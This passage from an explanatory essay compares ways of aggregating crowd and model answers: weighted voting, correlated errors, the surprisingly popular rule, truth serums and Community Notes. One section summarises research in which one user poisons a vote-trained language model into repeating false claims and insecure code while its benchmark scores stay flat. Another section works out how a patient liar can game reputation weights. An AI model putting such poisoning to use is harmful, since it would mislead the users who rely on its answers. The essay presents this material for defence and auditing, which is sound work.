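However, −0.9 is also a square root of 0.81. The same 300 answers would be just as likely if Anna were right 5% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 40%, with the correct answer to every question reversed. The answers alone can't distinguish these two cases, so anyone using the method has to assume that people are better than chance. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) requires at least three people whose answers carry information, and an average reliability above chance. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists other assumptions that researchers commonly make, such as that nobody is worse than chance, or that one particular person is known not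 to be.

This is a weaker condition than having a mostly competent crowd. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the crowd are spammers and majority voting fails, but the Dawid-Skene method still converges to the truth quickly. The method gives someone who answers at random a weight near zero, so they do little harm. A majority with the same misconception is far more dangerous, because it makes people who know better look unreliable.

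The method also assumes that a person is equally good at every question of the same type. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) notes that this assumption is likely to fail when some questions are harder than others. For example, a player who is excellent at questions about cats and dogs may know nothing about lagomorphs.

*SURF* (2020) applied the idea to a live classifier whose users correct its labels while busy with other things. The set of users was fixed, so the program could keep a record of each one. 20Q could not have done this with its table, because each cell holds only a running total and not who gave which answer.

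### When counting votes is enough

A simple majority vote is sometimes already optimal, meaning that no other rule could do better with the same votes, even one that knew the true error rates. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is the case. For yes/no questions, suppose all annotators have the same error rate, which is below one half and is the same whether the correct answer is yes or no. A simple majority is then optimal when that error rate is lower than the share of questions with the rarer correct answer.

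Suppose 10% of the animals in a list are rodents, and three annotators, each wrong 20% of the time, vote two to one that an animal is a rodent. The two opposing votes cancel, and the remaining vote for "rodent" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, so the animal is probably not a rodent despite the majority. If the annotators were wrong only 5% of the time, the remaining vote would multiply the odds by 19, and the animal would probably be a rodent. When half the animals are rodents, the majority answer is always the best guess if the annotators are equally reliable.

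Real annotators are rarely equally reliable, and results on real data are mixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares error rates on three sets of crowd labels.

| Dataset | Items | Majority voting | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 108 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Text retrieval | 19,033 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

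Purificato and colleagues got very different results with other datasets. On one with 4,999 items, majority voting was 88.7% accurate and the Dawid-Skene method 50.2%. The two possible answers were equally common, so random guessing would have scored about the same as Dawid-Skene. The majority's accuracy shows that the annotators' answers were informative, so the method had probably settled on a bad solution. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that it can get stuck at a solution that is better only than similar ones, and that the starting guess matters. A developer who uses it should at least compare its answers with the majority's, and look into any large difference before trusting the weights.

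### Crowds compared with experts

Defenders of aggregation also point to direct comparisons between ordinary people and experts. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to do five language tasks that experts had already done. One was rating the emotions in news headlines, where it took an average of four untrained workers to match one expert. In another, ten workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their majority agreed with the expert label for 89.7% of 800 pairs. This is the textual entailment dataset in the table above, where weighting the workers raises agreement to nearly 93%.

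Language models now do such tasks easily, and the study is mainly of interest as evidence about crowds. It judged answers by whether they agreed with those of experts, who can be wrong. When Aroyo and Welty's medical experts read a causal claim into a sentence that did not make one, this kind of scoring would have counted the crowd's better answer as an error.

News is a harder test, because people have political reasons to believe some stories and doubt others. In a study published in 2021, Jennifer Allen and colleagues used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk saw only the headline and opening lines. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers'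 ratings correlated with one another.

The errors cancel partly because the group is politically balanced. Suppose Democrats rate a story one point too high and Republicans rate it one point too low. In a balanced group, the two errors cancel. In a group of 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points too high, and adding more people in the same proportions would not reduce the error. A system that learns from whoever happens to press a button has no such balance unless its developers create it.

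The standard was also fairly lenient, since the professionals often disagreed with each other. In a less encouraging study from the same year, William Godel and colleagues had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting rules nor machine learning models that used the crowd's answers did as well as the professionals, and both worked best when they used only answers from people who knew a lot about politics.

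The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they differ in several ways, including which stories they used and how they scored the crowd. Together they suggest that a small, balanced crowd is a cheap and useful first filter for news, but that dropping the professionals would be rash. Very recent stories may be especially hard to judge, because few people have independent knowledge of them yet.

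### Deliberately false answers

So far the errors have been honest. The usual reply to worries about liars is that a large crowd dilutes them, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a share f of the voters always give the false answer and everyone else is right with probability p. The overall share of correct answers is p(1 − f), which stays above one half as long as

f < 1 − 1/(2p).

If honest users are right 90% of the time, the majority answer stays correct until 44% of users are liars. If honest users are right only 60% of the time, 17% is enough to make the majority wrong. Majority voting therefore protects easy questions well, but hard ones much less.

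Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested the dilution argument on language models. They found that one person with ordinary user access could plant false claims in a model that learns from votes, and the trained model then repeated them to other people. Asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and between 51% and 65% afterwards. Its score on a test of general knowledge stayed at about 60%, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the change.

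For false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the total.

The formula above fails here because it assumes that honest and dishonest users vote on the same question, and nobody else had any reason to ask about an invented animal. As with 20Q's obscure objects, honest votes on other subjects do little to correct a false claim about the animal. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation: ordinary feedback mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions, so it doesn't cancel the false signal. A large crowd therefore protects a belief only if enough honest people vote on that belief.

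The experiment was limited to simulated feedback and small open models with about seven billion parameters. Commercial developers may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't see. The false claims about the animal and the financial news also rarely came up when the model answered freely instead of choosing between two statements. In a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the false claim about the animal appeared in 16% of free answers. Insecure programming habits carried over much more easily and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under a second training method as comparable, but their figures, 11% for forced choices and 5% for free answers, are much lower. Their work is good evidence that developers can't rely on dilution as their only defence, but it doesn't establish how easily someone could manipulate a large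 commercial assistant in the same way.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to cap each user's influence. 20Q does this for single answers, since none counts for more than 4 points, but its learning rule doesn't stop one person from playing the same object a thousand times. If an assistant's developers accept at most five votes per account in each round of training, casting a hundred false votes in one round requires twenty accounts. This would hinder a prankster but only slightly hinder an organisation, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the developers can check that accounts belong to different people.

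Reputation weights give more influence to users with a good record. The Dawid-Skene method does this automatically, and it can even learn from a consistent liar. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so their "yes" counts as a fairly strong "no". But the method assumes that people behave the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out. A patient liar can exploit this by answering 99 of 100 questions correctly and lying only on the one that matters to them. Their record gives them a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, which is enough to outvote two honest users who are each right 90% of the time and have a combined weight of 4.39. A group of liars can also look reliable by supporting one another's answers.

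Hostile answers may be uncommon on paid platforms. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* cites evidence that the worst workers there answer at random and are not hostile. Public feedback buttons, however, are open to people with quite different motives.

For numerical answers, a robust average such as the median limits how far any one person can shift the result. In Plymouth, a competitor could have raised the mean to 1,250 pounds by adding one card that read about 43,000. That card would have moved the median at most to the next guess in the list. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, examine several such rules and conclude that the median performs reasonably well, although many methods of aggregation remain open to strategic voting. The median is little help with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, because the median of yes/no answers is the majority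 answer.

The remaining option is auditing, which Hillel and colleagues call for. An auditor could look for topics on which nearly all the feedback comes from one account or a few new ones, and compare the model's answers on those topics before and after each round of training. General test scores are not enough, because Hillel and colleagues' scores barely changed. The audit requires records of who voted on what, and someone still has to know which of the two answers is true. A suspicious claim about the stock market takes a minute to check, but for a claim about an obscure species or a private individual, the few users who gave the feedback may be the system's only source of information.

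## The view that users share their mistakes

Honest users can also mislead a system, because they often make the same mistakes. Most of them went to similar schools and picked up the same popular beliefs. People who hold this view accept that combining many answers reduces error when the errors are independent, but they doubt that users' errors are independent.

### Condorcet's theorem in reverse

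Condorcet's theorem also works in the wrong direction. If n independent voters are each right with probability p, and n is odd, then

P(n, p) = 1 − P(n, 1 − p),

because a wrong majority at p = 0.35 is exactly as likely as a right one at p = 0.65. At p = 0.35, a single voter is wrong 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 99.9% of the time.

The system's confidence also grows as votes accumulate. If it assumes that each user is right 60% of the time, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When 60 out of 100 players say that a rabbit is a rodent, the 20 surplus votes give odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. When 600 out of 1,000 say so, the odds are about 10³⁵ to 1. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that one cannot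 tell from the size of the split that the majority is wrong.

### What a thousand answers are worth

For numerical answers, the cost of shared error has a simple formula. Suppose that each of n answers has variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

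σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

With independent answers it would be σ²/n, so the n correlated answers are only as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the *effective number* of answers. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook, since one person's error then accounts for only 1% of the variation in another's. But at r = 0.1, ten answers are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten.

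Errors can be correlated simply because some questions mislead most people. For example, each person might answer eight out of ten yes/no questions correctly with probability 0.7, but the other two, which involve a common misconception, with probability 0.35.

| Voters per question | Majority right on the eight | Majority right on the two | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 63% |
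| 11 | 92% | 15% | 77% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 80% |

As the crowd grows, overall accuracy approaches 80% and stays there, because the majority ends up right on eight questions and wrong on two. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be right more than half the time on each question separately, so an average of 63% across the questions is not enough. The correlation between two voters across the ten questions is 0.084, which is the variance of their chance of being right, 0.0196, divided by 0.63 × 0.37. With that correlation, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most about twelve independent voters.

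More voters can even make the majority less accurate. If people are right 90% of the time on the eight questions and 45% on the other two, a majority of 11 gets 87% right overall. A majority of 101 gets 83%, and larger crowds fall towards 80%. The small crowd does better because it more often gets the misleading questions right by luck.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, proved that as votes are added, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. They tested this by sampling up to 30 answers per question from each of 13 fairly small language models, and the predictions were within half a percentage point on average. On school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34% of the time and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time, but voting improved almost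 nothing over a single answer. Averaging also did little to improve rough numerical estimates, because about 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated every time it answered the same question.

### Mistakes in public surveys

Surveys of population shares give examples of the public being wrong in the same direction. In a 2014 poll, Ipsos MORI asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about the make-up of their own country. The average estimate of the share of immigrants was too high in every country, sometimes by a factor of eight. In a Gallup poll, Americans put the share of LGBT people at over 20%, when the true figure was probably closer to 3%. A system that averaged these answers would be badly wrong however many people it asked.

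Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of this error has little to do with the groups concerned. They reanalysed the Ipsos MORI poll and a survey of 38,339 people in 20 European countries. On 114 of 118 items, people overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones, whatever the topic. People show the same pattern in laboratory studies when they estimate the proportion of white dots on a screen. People who are unsure have good reason to move an extreme estimate towards a more typical value, because their own experience may be unrepresentative.

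In their model, people make this adjustment on the log-odds scale. If the typical share is 50%, a person who perceives the true share t correctly will report an estimate e such that

ln(e/(1 − e)) = γ ln(t/(1 − t)),

where γ is the weight on what they perceive. With γ = 0.4, a true share of 3% becomes an estimate of 20%, and a true share of 90% becomes 71%. Allowing for such an adjustment, with values fitted to the data, cut the typical error from 17 to 6 percentage points in the Ipsos MORI poll and from 9 to 5 in the European survey. By this measure, most countries' estimates of immigration were actually lower than the model predicts for a group of that size.

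*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger analysis, of 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. It found the same errors for groups with no political significance, such as Americans who own a washing machine. Prejudice and media coverage do not easily explain this. But rescaling is probably not the whole explanation. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) describes experiments in which 45% of the faces shown to participants were Black and the average estimate was above 50%. Adjusting an estimate towards a typical minority share, which is at most 50%, cannot push it past 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that rescaling contributes to the overestimates, but that minorities also stand out in perception and memory.

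For a system that learns from users' answers, the cause of an error determines whether it can be corrected. Rescaling distorts people's estimates in a shared, known way, so if developers can estimate γ from a few shares they already know, they can run the formula backwards and turn a reported 20% into 3%. No such formula exists for "Is a rabbit a rodent?", where the majority is simply wrong. Landy and colleagues don't claim to explain away errors of that kind, and they accept that people are often badly misinformed about matters other than numbers.

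### Misconceptions in language models

Language models can acquire popular misconceptions before any user votes on their answers, because they learn from text that people wrote. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest only repeated that you smash a mirror.

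The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues expected this trend, since a model that imitates human text better also imitates its falsehoods better. The 58% is not an estimate of how truthful models were in general, because for just over half the questions, the team had tried out candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. The human score of 94% came from one participant who could look things up on the internet, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary users would answer from memory.

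Models have since improved a great deal. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou had groups of five models vote on TruthfulQA. The majority was right on about 85% of questions and wrong on about 8%, with no majority on the rest. These models picked from fixed answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 58%. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the test, since *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data. Lin and Evans, with James Chua, released a two-choice version in January 2025. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses another problem, which is that surface features of the answers can give away which one is true.

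TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence of how models acquire shared errors than of how many they have now. The errors it tests are also relatively easy to correct, because reliable public sources usually give the right answers. A false belief that nobody has yet documented as false would be much harder to find and remove.

### Agreement among AI advisers

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask several others, and developers use panels of models to check or grade answers. Agreement among the models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39).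 All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges.

Unanimity can mislead when advisers share a misconception. Suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous panel of three is right 98.5% of the time. Now suppose that all advisers share a misconception on one question in ten, and that each is independently right 89% of the time on the rest, which keeps their overall accuracy at 80%. A unanimous panel of three is then right 86% of the time, and a unanimous panel of nine only 76%. Accuracy falls because each extra adviser makes unanimity less likely on the ordinary questions, where any of them might make a mistake, but not on the questions where they all share the misconception.

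Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. The method rates models that share errors as reliable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The same study found human panels about twice as independent as the AI panel, but the comparison favors people. The correct label for each item was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so a misreading that most annotators shared would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would count as wrong. People could be much less independent on factual questions, where the majority doesn't define the answer.

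Several of Kohli's models are now old, but greater accuracy may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models made more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes gave no way of telling which one.

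Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the error that remains in an infinitely large panel of models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including telling true answers from misconceptions in TruthfulQA. They treat each vote as a hidden score that partly depends on a factor common to all the models. For openly available models from different developers, the correlation between these scores was about 0.6. If every model is right 80% of the time, their formula gives an error of about 14% for an unlimited panel, which removes less than a third of a single model's errors.

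Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the check misses a consistent misconception, because a player who says that a rabbit is a rodent will also deny that it isn't one.

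### When diversity helps

Defenders of aggregation reply that a more varied crowd would help. Suppose that answers have a correlation of 0.1 within a group of users but only 0.02 between groups. A crowd from one group is worth at most ten independent answers, however large it is. If the crowd comes equally from five groups, the average correlation is (0.1 + 4 × 0.02)/5 = 0.036, and the limit rises to about 28. But if the correlation between groups is also 0.1, because they all learned the same thing, the limit stays at ten.

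Combining feedback from different groups helps when the groups make different mistakes. Politically balanced groups can judge news well because the errors of Democrats and Republicans partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect the two parties to make different mistakes about rabbits. Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly.

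Part of the reason is that individual accuracy matters as well. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept

0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8

of them. That is 9.8% at r = 0.36 and 8.2% at r = 0.26. If the more independent partner accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the figure goes back up to 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

Choosing advisers by how they behave works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers to unrelated prompts when it compressed them together. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed team of five models beat each of its members on rough numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate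 can offset another's underestimate. On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

Keeping users apart also helps, but only with errors that spread between them. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature while seeing one another's earlier estimates. In some groups, the software altered each estimate separately for every person who saw it. In others, it altered the estimate once and showed everyone the same wrong number. The groups that saw the same wrong number spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value, because their members were all relying on the same error. But many participants had already strayed from the accurate thermometer in the first round, mostly in the same direction. Keeping them apart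 could not have prevented this, because they had not yet seen anyone else's answers.

With rabbits, a new group of players would help if most of them knew that rabbits aren't rodents. If 40% of existing players and 80% of the new group answer correctly, the combined majority is right once the new group makes up more than a quarter of all players. Below that share, the combined vote still favours "rodent". Counting the two groups separately would at least show that they disagree, and therefore that one majority is wrong, but not which one.

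## The view that better questions can recover the truth

A vote records only which answer each person prefers, but people often know more than that. For example, someone who knows that rabbits aren't rodents may also know that most people think they are. On this view, a system can still learn the right answer from a mostly mistaken crowd if it asks for more than a vote or looks more closely at who agrees with whom.

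### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say "yes" because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. To illustrate the rule, suppose that 60% of people say "yes" in the real world, and that 90% would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital. People know these two percentages but don't know which case they are in, and at first they think both are equally likely.

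Someone who remembers "yes" gives a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% that Philadelphia is the capital, and so expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say "yes". Someone who remembers "no" gives a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and so expects 66% to say "yes". The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% actually say "yes", so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the rule picks it.

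The same argument works with other numbers. Let a be the share of people who say "yes" when "yes" is right, and b the share who say "yes" when "no" is right. Every prediction is a weighted average of a and b, so the average prediction lies between them. The actual share is a when "yes" is right and b when "no" is right. If a is larger than b, the actual share is above the average prediction in the first case and below it in the second. Majority voting works only if a is above one half and b is below it, but this rule works whenever people give an answer more often when it is true than when it is false.

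Asking people how confident they are can fail to identify the correct answer, even when those people are perfectly rational. Prelec and colleagues show this with two imaginary polls that have the same votes and the same confidence but opposite correct answers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
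| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two polls.

### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where they also asked for confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

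The rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. For 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average predicted split was between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little information to use. As the economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, if people don't know what others think and their predictions average 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer.

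The art prices show that the rule can help experts too. Most artworks are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a painting sensibly guesses a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but there was only a 10% chance that a majority of the professionals would do so. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

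These tests favoured the rule because they contained many questions that majorities get wrong. Every question about capitals named the largest city in the state, which invites the mistake that the rule corrects. The general knowledge questions came from a pilot in which majorities had been wrong on 39 of the 80. In a table like 20Q's, where most majorities are probably right, the rule would have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to overturn. Suppose 3% of players press "yes" by mistake when the game asks whether a carrot is an animal, and players had predicted on average that 1% would answer "yes". "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, and the rule classifies carrots as animals. A developer would be wise to use the rule only on questions where opinion is divided.

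The rule also needs some people to know the answer. Suppose nobody knows how zoologists classify rabbits, and 60% call them rodents because of their teeth. They would say so however zoologists classified rabbits, so a and b are both 60%, and ideal predictions would also be 60%. With real people, small errors in the predictions would decide the outcome.

Even an informed minority is not enough if its members don't realise they are a minority. Suppose the 60% who call a rabbit a rodent expect 70% of people to agree with them. If the other 40% expect 65% of people to say "rodent", the average prediction is 68%. The actual share is lower, so the rule correctly rejects "rodent". But if the 40% assume most people know what they know, and expect only 30% to say "rodent", the average prediction is 54%. The actual share is now higher than predicted, so the rule wrongly selects "rodent".

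Forecasts are a harder test than questions about capitals, because nobody knows the result yet. In 2020, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried the rule on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It slightly outperformed other methods when applied to the answers of people with measured expertise. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single answers to ranked lists. It suggests that when people have time to answer only one question in detail, a detailed prediction of other people's answers may be more useful than a detailed vote.

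### Paying people to answer honestly

Predictions can also help with people who have a reason to lie. If the truth were known, a company could simply pay for correct answers. In 2004, Prelec proposed a payment rule for cases where it isn't, called the *Bayesian truth serum*. A person who gives answer k receives the score

ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where x_k is the share of people who gave that answer, y_k is the (geometric) average of everyone's predictions for it, p_j is this person's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The sum covers all possible answers. It is never above zero and reaches zero when the person's predictions are exactly right, so it rewards careful predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

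With the illustrative Philadelphia numbers, and if everyone else is honest, the first term comes to this:

| | If Philadelphia is the capital | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "yes" | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Score for "no" | −0.83 | 0.42 |

Someone who remembers "yes" thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and can expect 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.20, or about 0.02, for saying "yes" and −0.33 for saying "no". Someone who remembers "no" puts the chance at 20% and can expect 0.17 for "no" and a loss for "yes". Both do best by telling the truth, even though the person running the survey never learns what the capital is. This works because people treat their own memory as evidence about other people's, so they expect whatever they remember to be more common than the rest of the crowd predicts.

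*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks people only for their own answers. The company uses each person's answer to predict the answer of another person, the peer, and pays more when that prediction turns out well. To do this, it has to know in advance how people's answers tend to go together. In the Philadelphia example, it knows that the peer will say "yes" with probability 78% if this person honestly says "yes", and 66% if this person honestly says "no". Suppose it pays $2 plus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the peer's actual answer. Someone who remembers "yes" then expects $1.47 for saying so and $1.44 for lying. Someone who remembers "no" expects $1.36 for honesty and $1.32 for lying.

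Answering honestly earns the most only if other people are honest too. If everyone says "yes" regardless of what they remember, each person gets 2 + ln 0.78 = $1.75, and anyone who switches to "no" gets $1.58. Always saying "yes" is therefore an equilibrium. It pays better than honesty, but the company learns nothing about Philadelphia. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a way to remove this incentive. Their scheme rewards two people for agreeing on the same question but subtracts the rate at which their answers to different questions agree. People who always say "yes" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

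Honest answers can also fail to show what a group collectively knows. In *Collective Intelligence in Science*, Osipov and Osipov (2026) give an example with three equally likely possibilities, one of which is the hypothesis a group of experts wants to test. One expert has ruled out the second possibility and another has ruled out the third. Together they have proved the hypothesis, but each honestly reports a probability of 50%. If the experts see one another's numbers and wrongly assume that they all found the same evidence, they will stay at 50%. Osipov and Osipov propose that experts explain their evidence in a chat attached to a play-money betting market.

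Payment rules could make paid annotators more careful and would give pranksters a reason to stop. But these rules reward people for saying what they believe, which doesn't correct sincere mistakes about rabbits.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is the largest system of this sort in daily use. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and looks for notes that people with opposing viewpoints find helpful. It doesn't ask raters to predict each other's answers.

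Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, describe the scoring. With "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u shows how generous the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness. X shows a note publicly if i_n is at least 0.40 and the note meets several other conditions.

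Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. The +1 camp gives note A an average rating of 1.0, and the −1 camp gives it 0.2. Both camps give note B 0.85. If 90% of the raters belong to the +1 camp, note A has the higher overall average, 0.92 against 0.85. But in the model, viewpoint accounts for most of note A's success. Its f_n is 0.4, half the gap between the camps, and its i_n is only 0.2, the midpoint of 0.6 minus the baseline. Note B has an f_n of 0 and an i_n of 0.45, so X would show note B.

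In practice, notes need more support than this, because the model penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. The penalty also makes the number of ratings important. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that a note with k ratings gets a score of about

r × k/(k + 9),

where r is the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict. To reach 0.40, r has to be 0.76 with ten ratings, but only 0.47 with fifty.

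Twitter, as X was then called, tested the method in surveys before adopting it. In one survey, people who saw a note selected by the method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes selected because at least 84% of raters had voted them "helpful" reduced agreement by 22%. In a later survey of different notes, those selected by the new method reduced agreement by 26%. Twitter also found that showing notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or share a post. This is fairly good evidence that selecting for agreement across viewpoints works better than counting votes, although the company was testing its own product.

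### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X shows are often accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But there are good public sources on vaccines, and a high score for published notes doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appeared.

Most proposed notes are never published. Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 of 857,256 proposed notes, or about 11%. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, reports publishing 6%. Many rejected notes were no doubt poor or unnecessary, but Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that met the other main conditions would qualify with enough further ratings of the same quality. Many of these notes had stopped getting ratings within a day.

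Delay matters because posts spread quickly. Earlier research that Laprevotte cites found that notes appeared, on average, 26 hours after the post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note attached within 12 hours reduces reposts by about 50%, while one attached after about 48 hours reduces them by less than 10%. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

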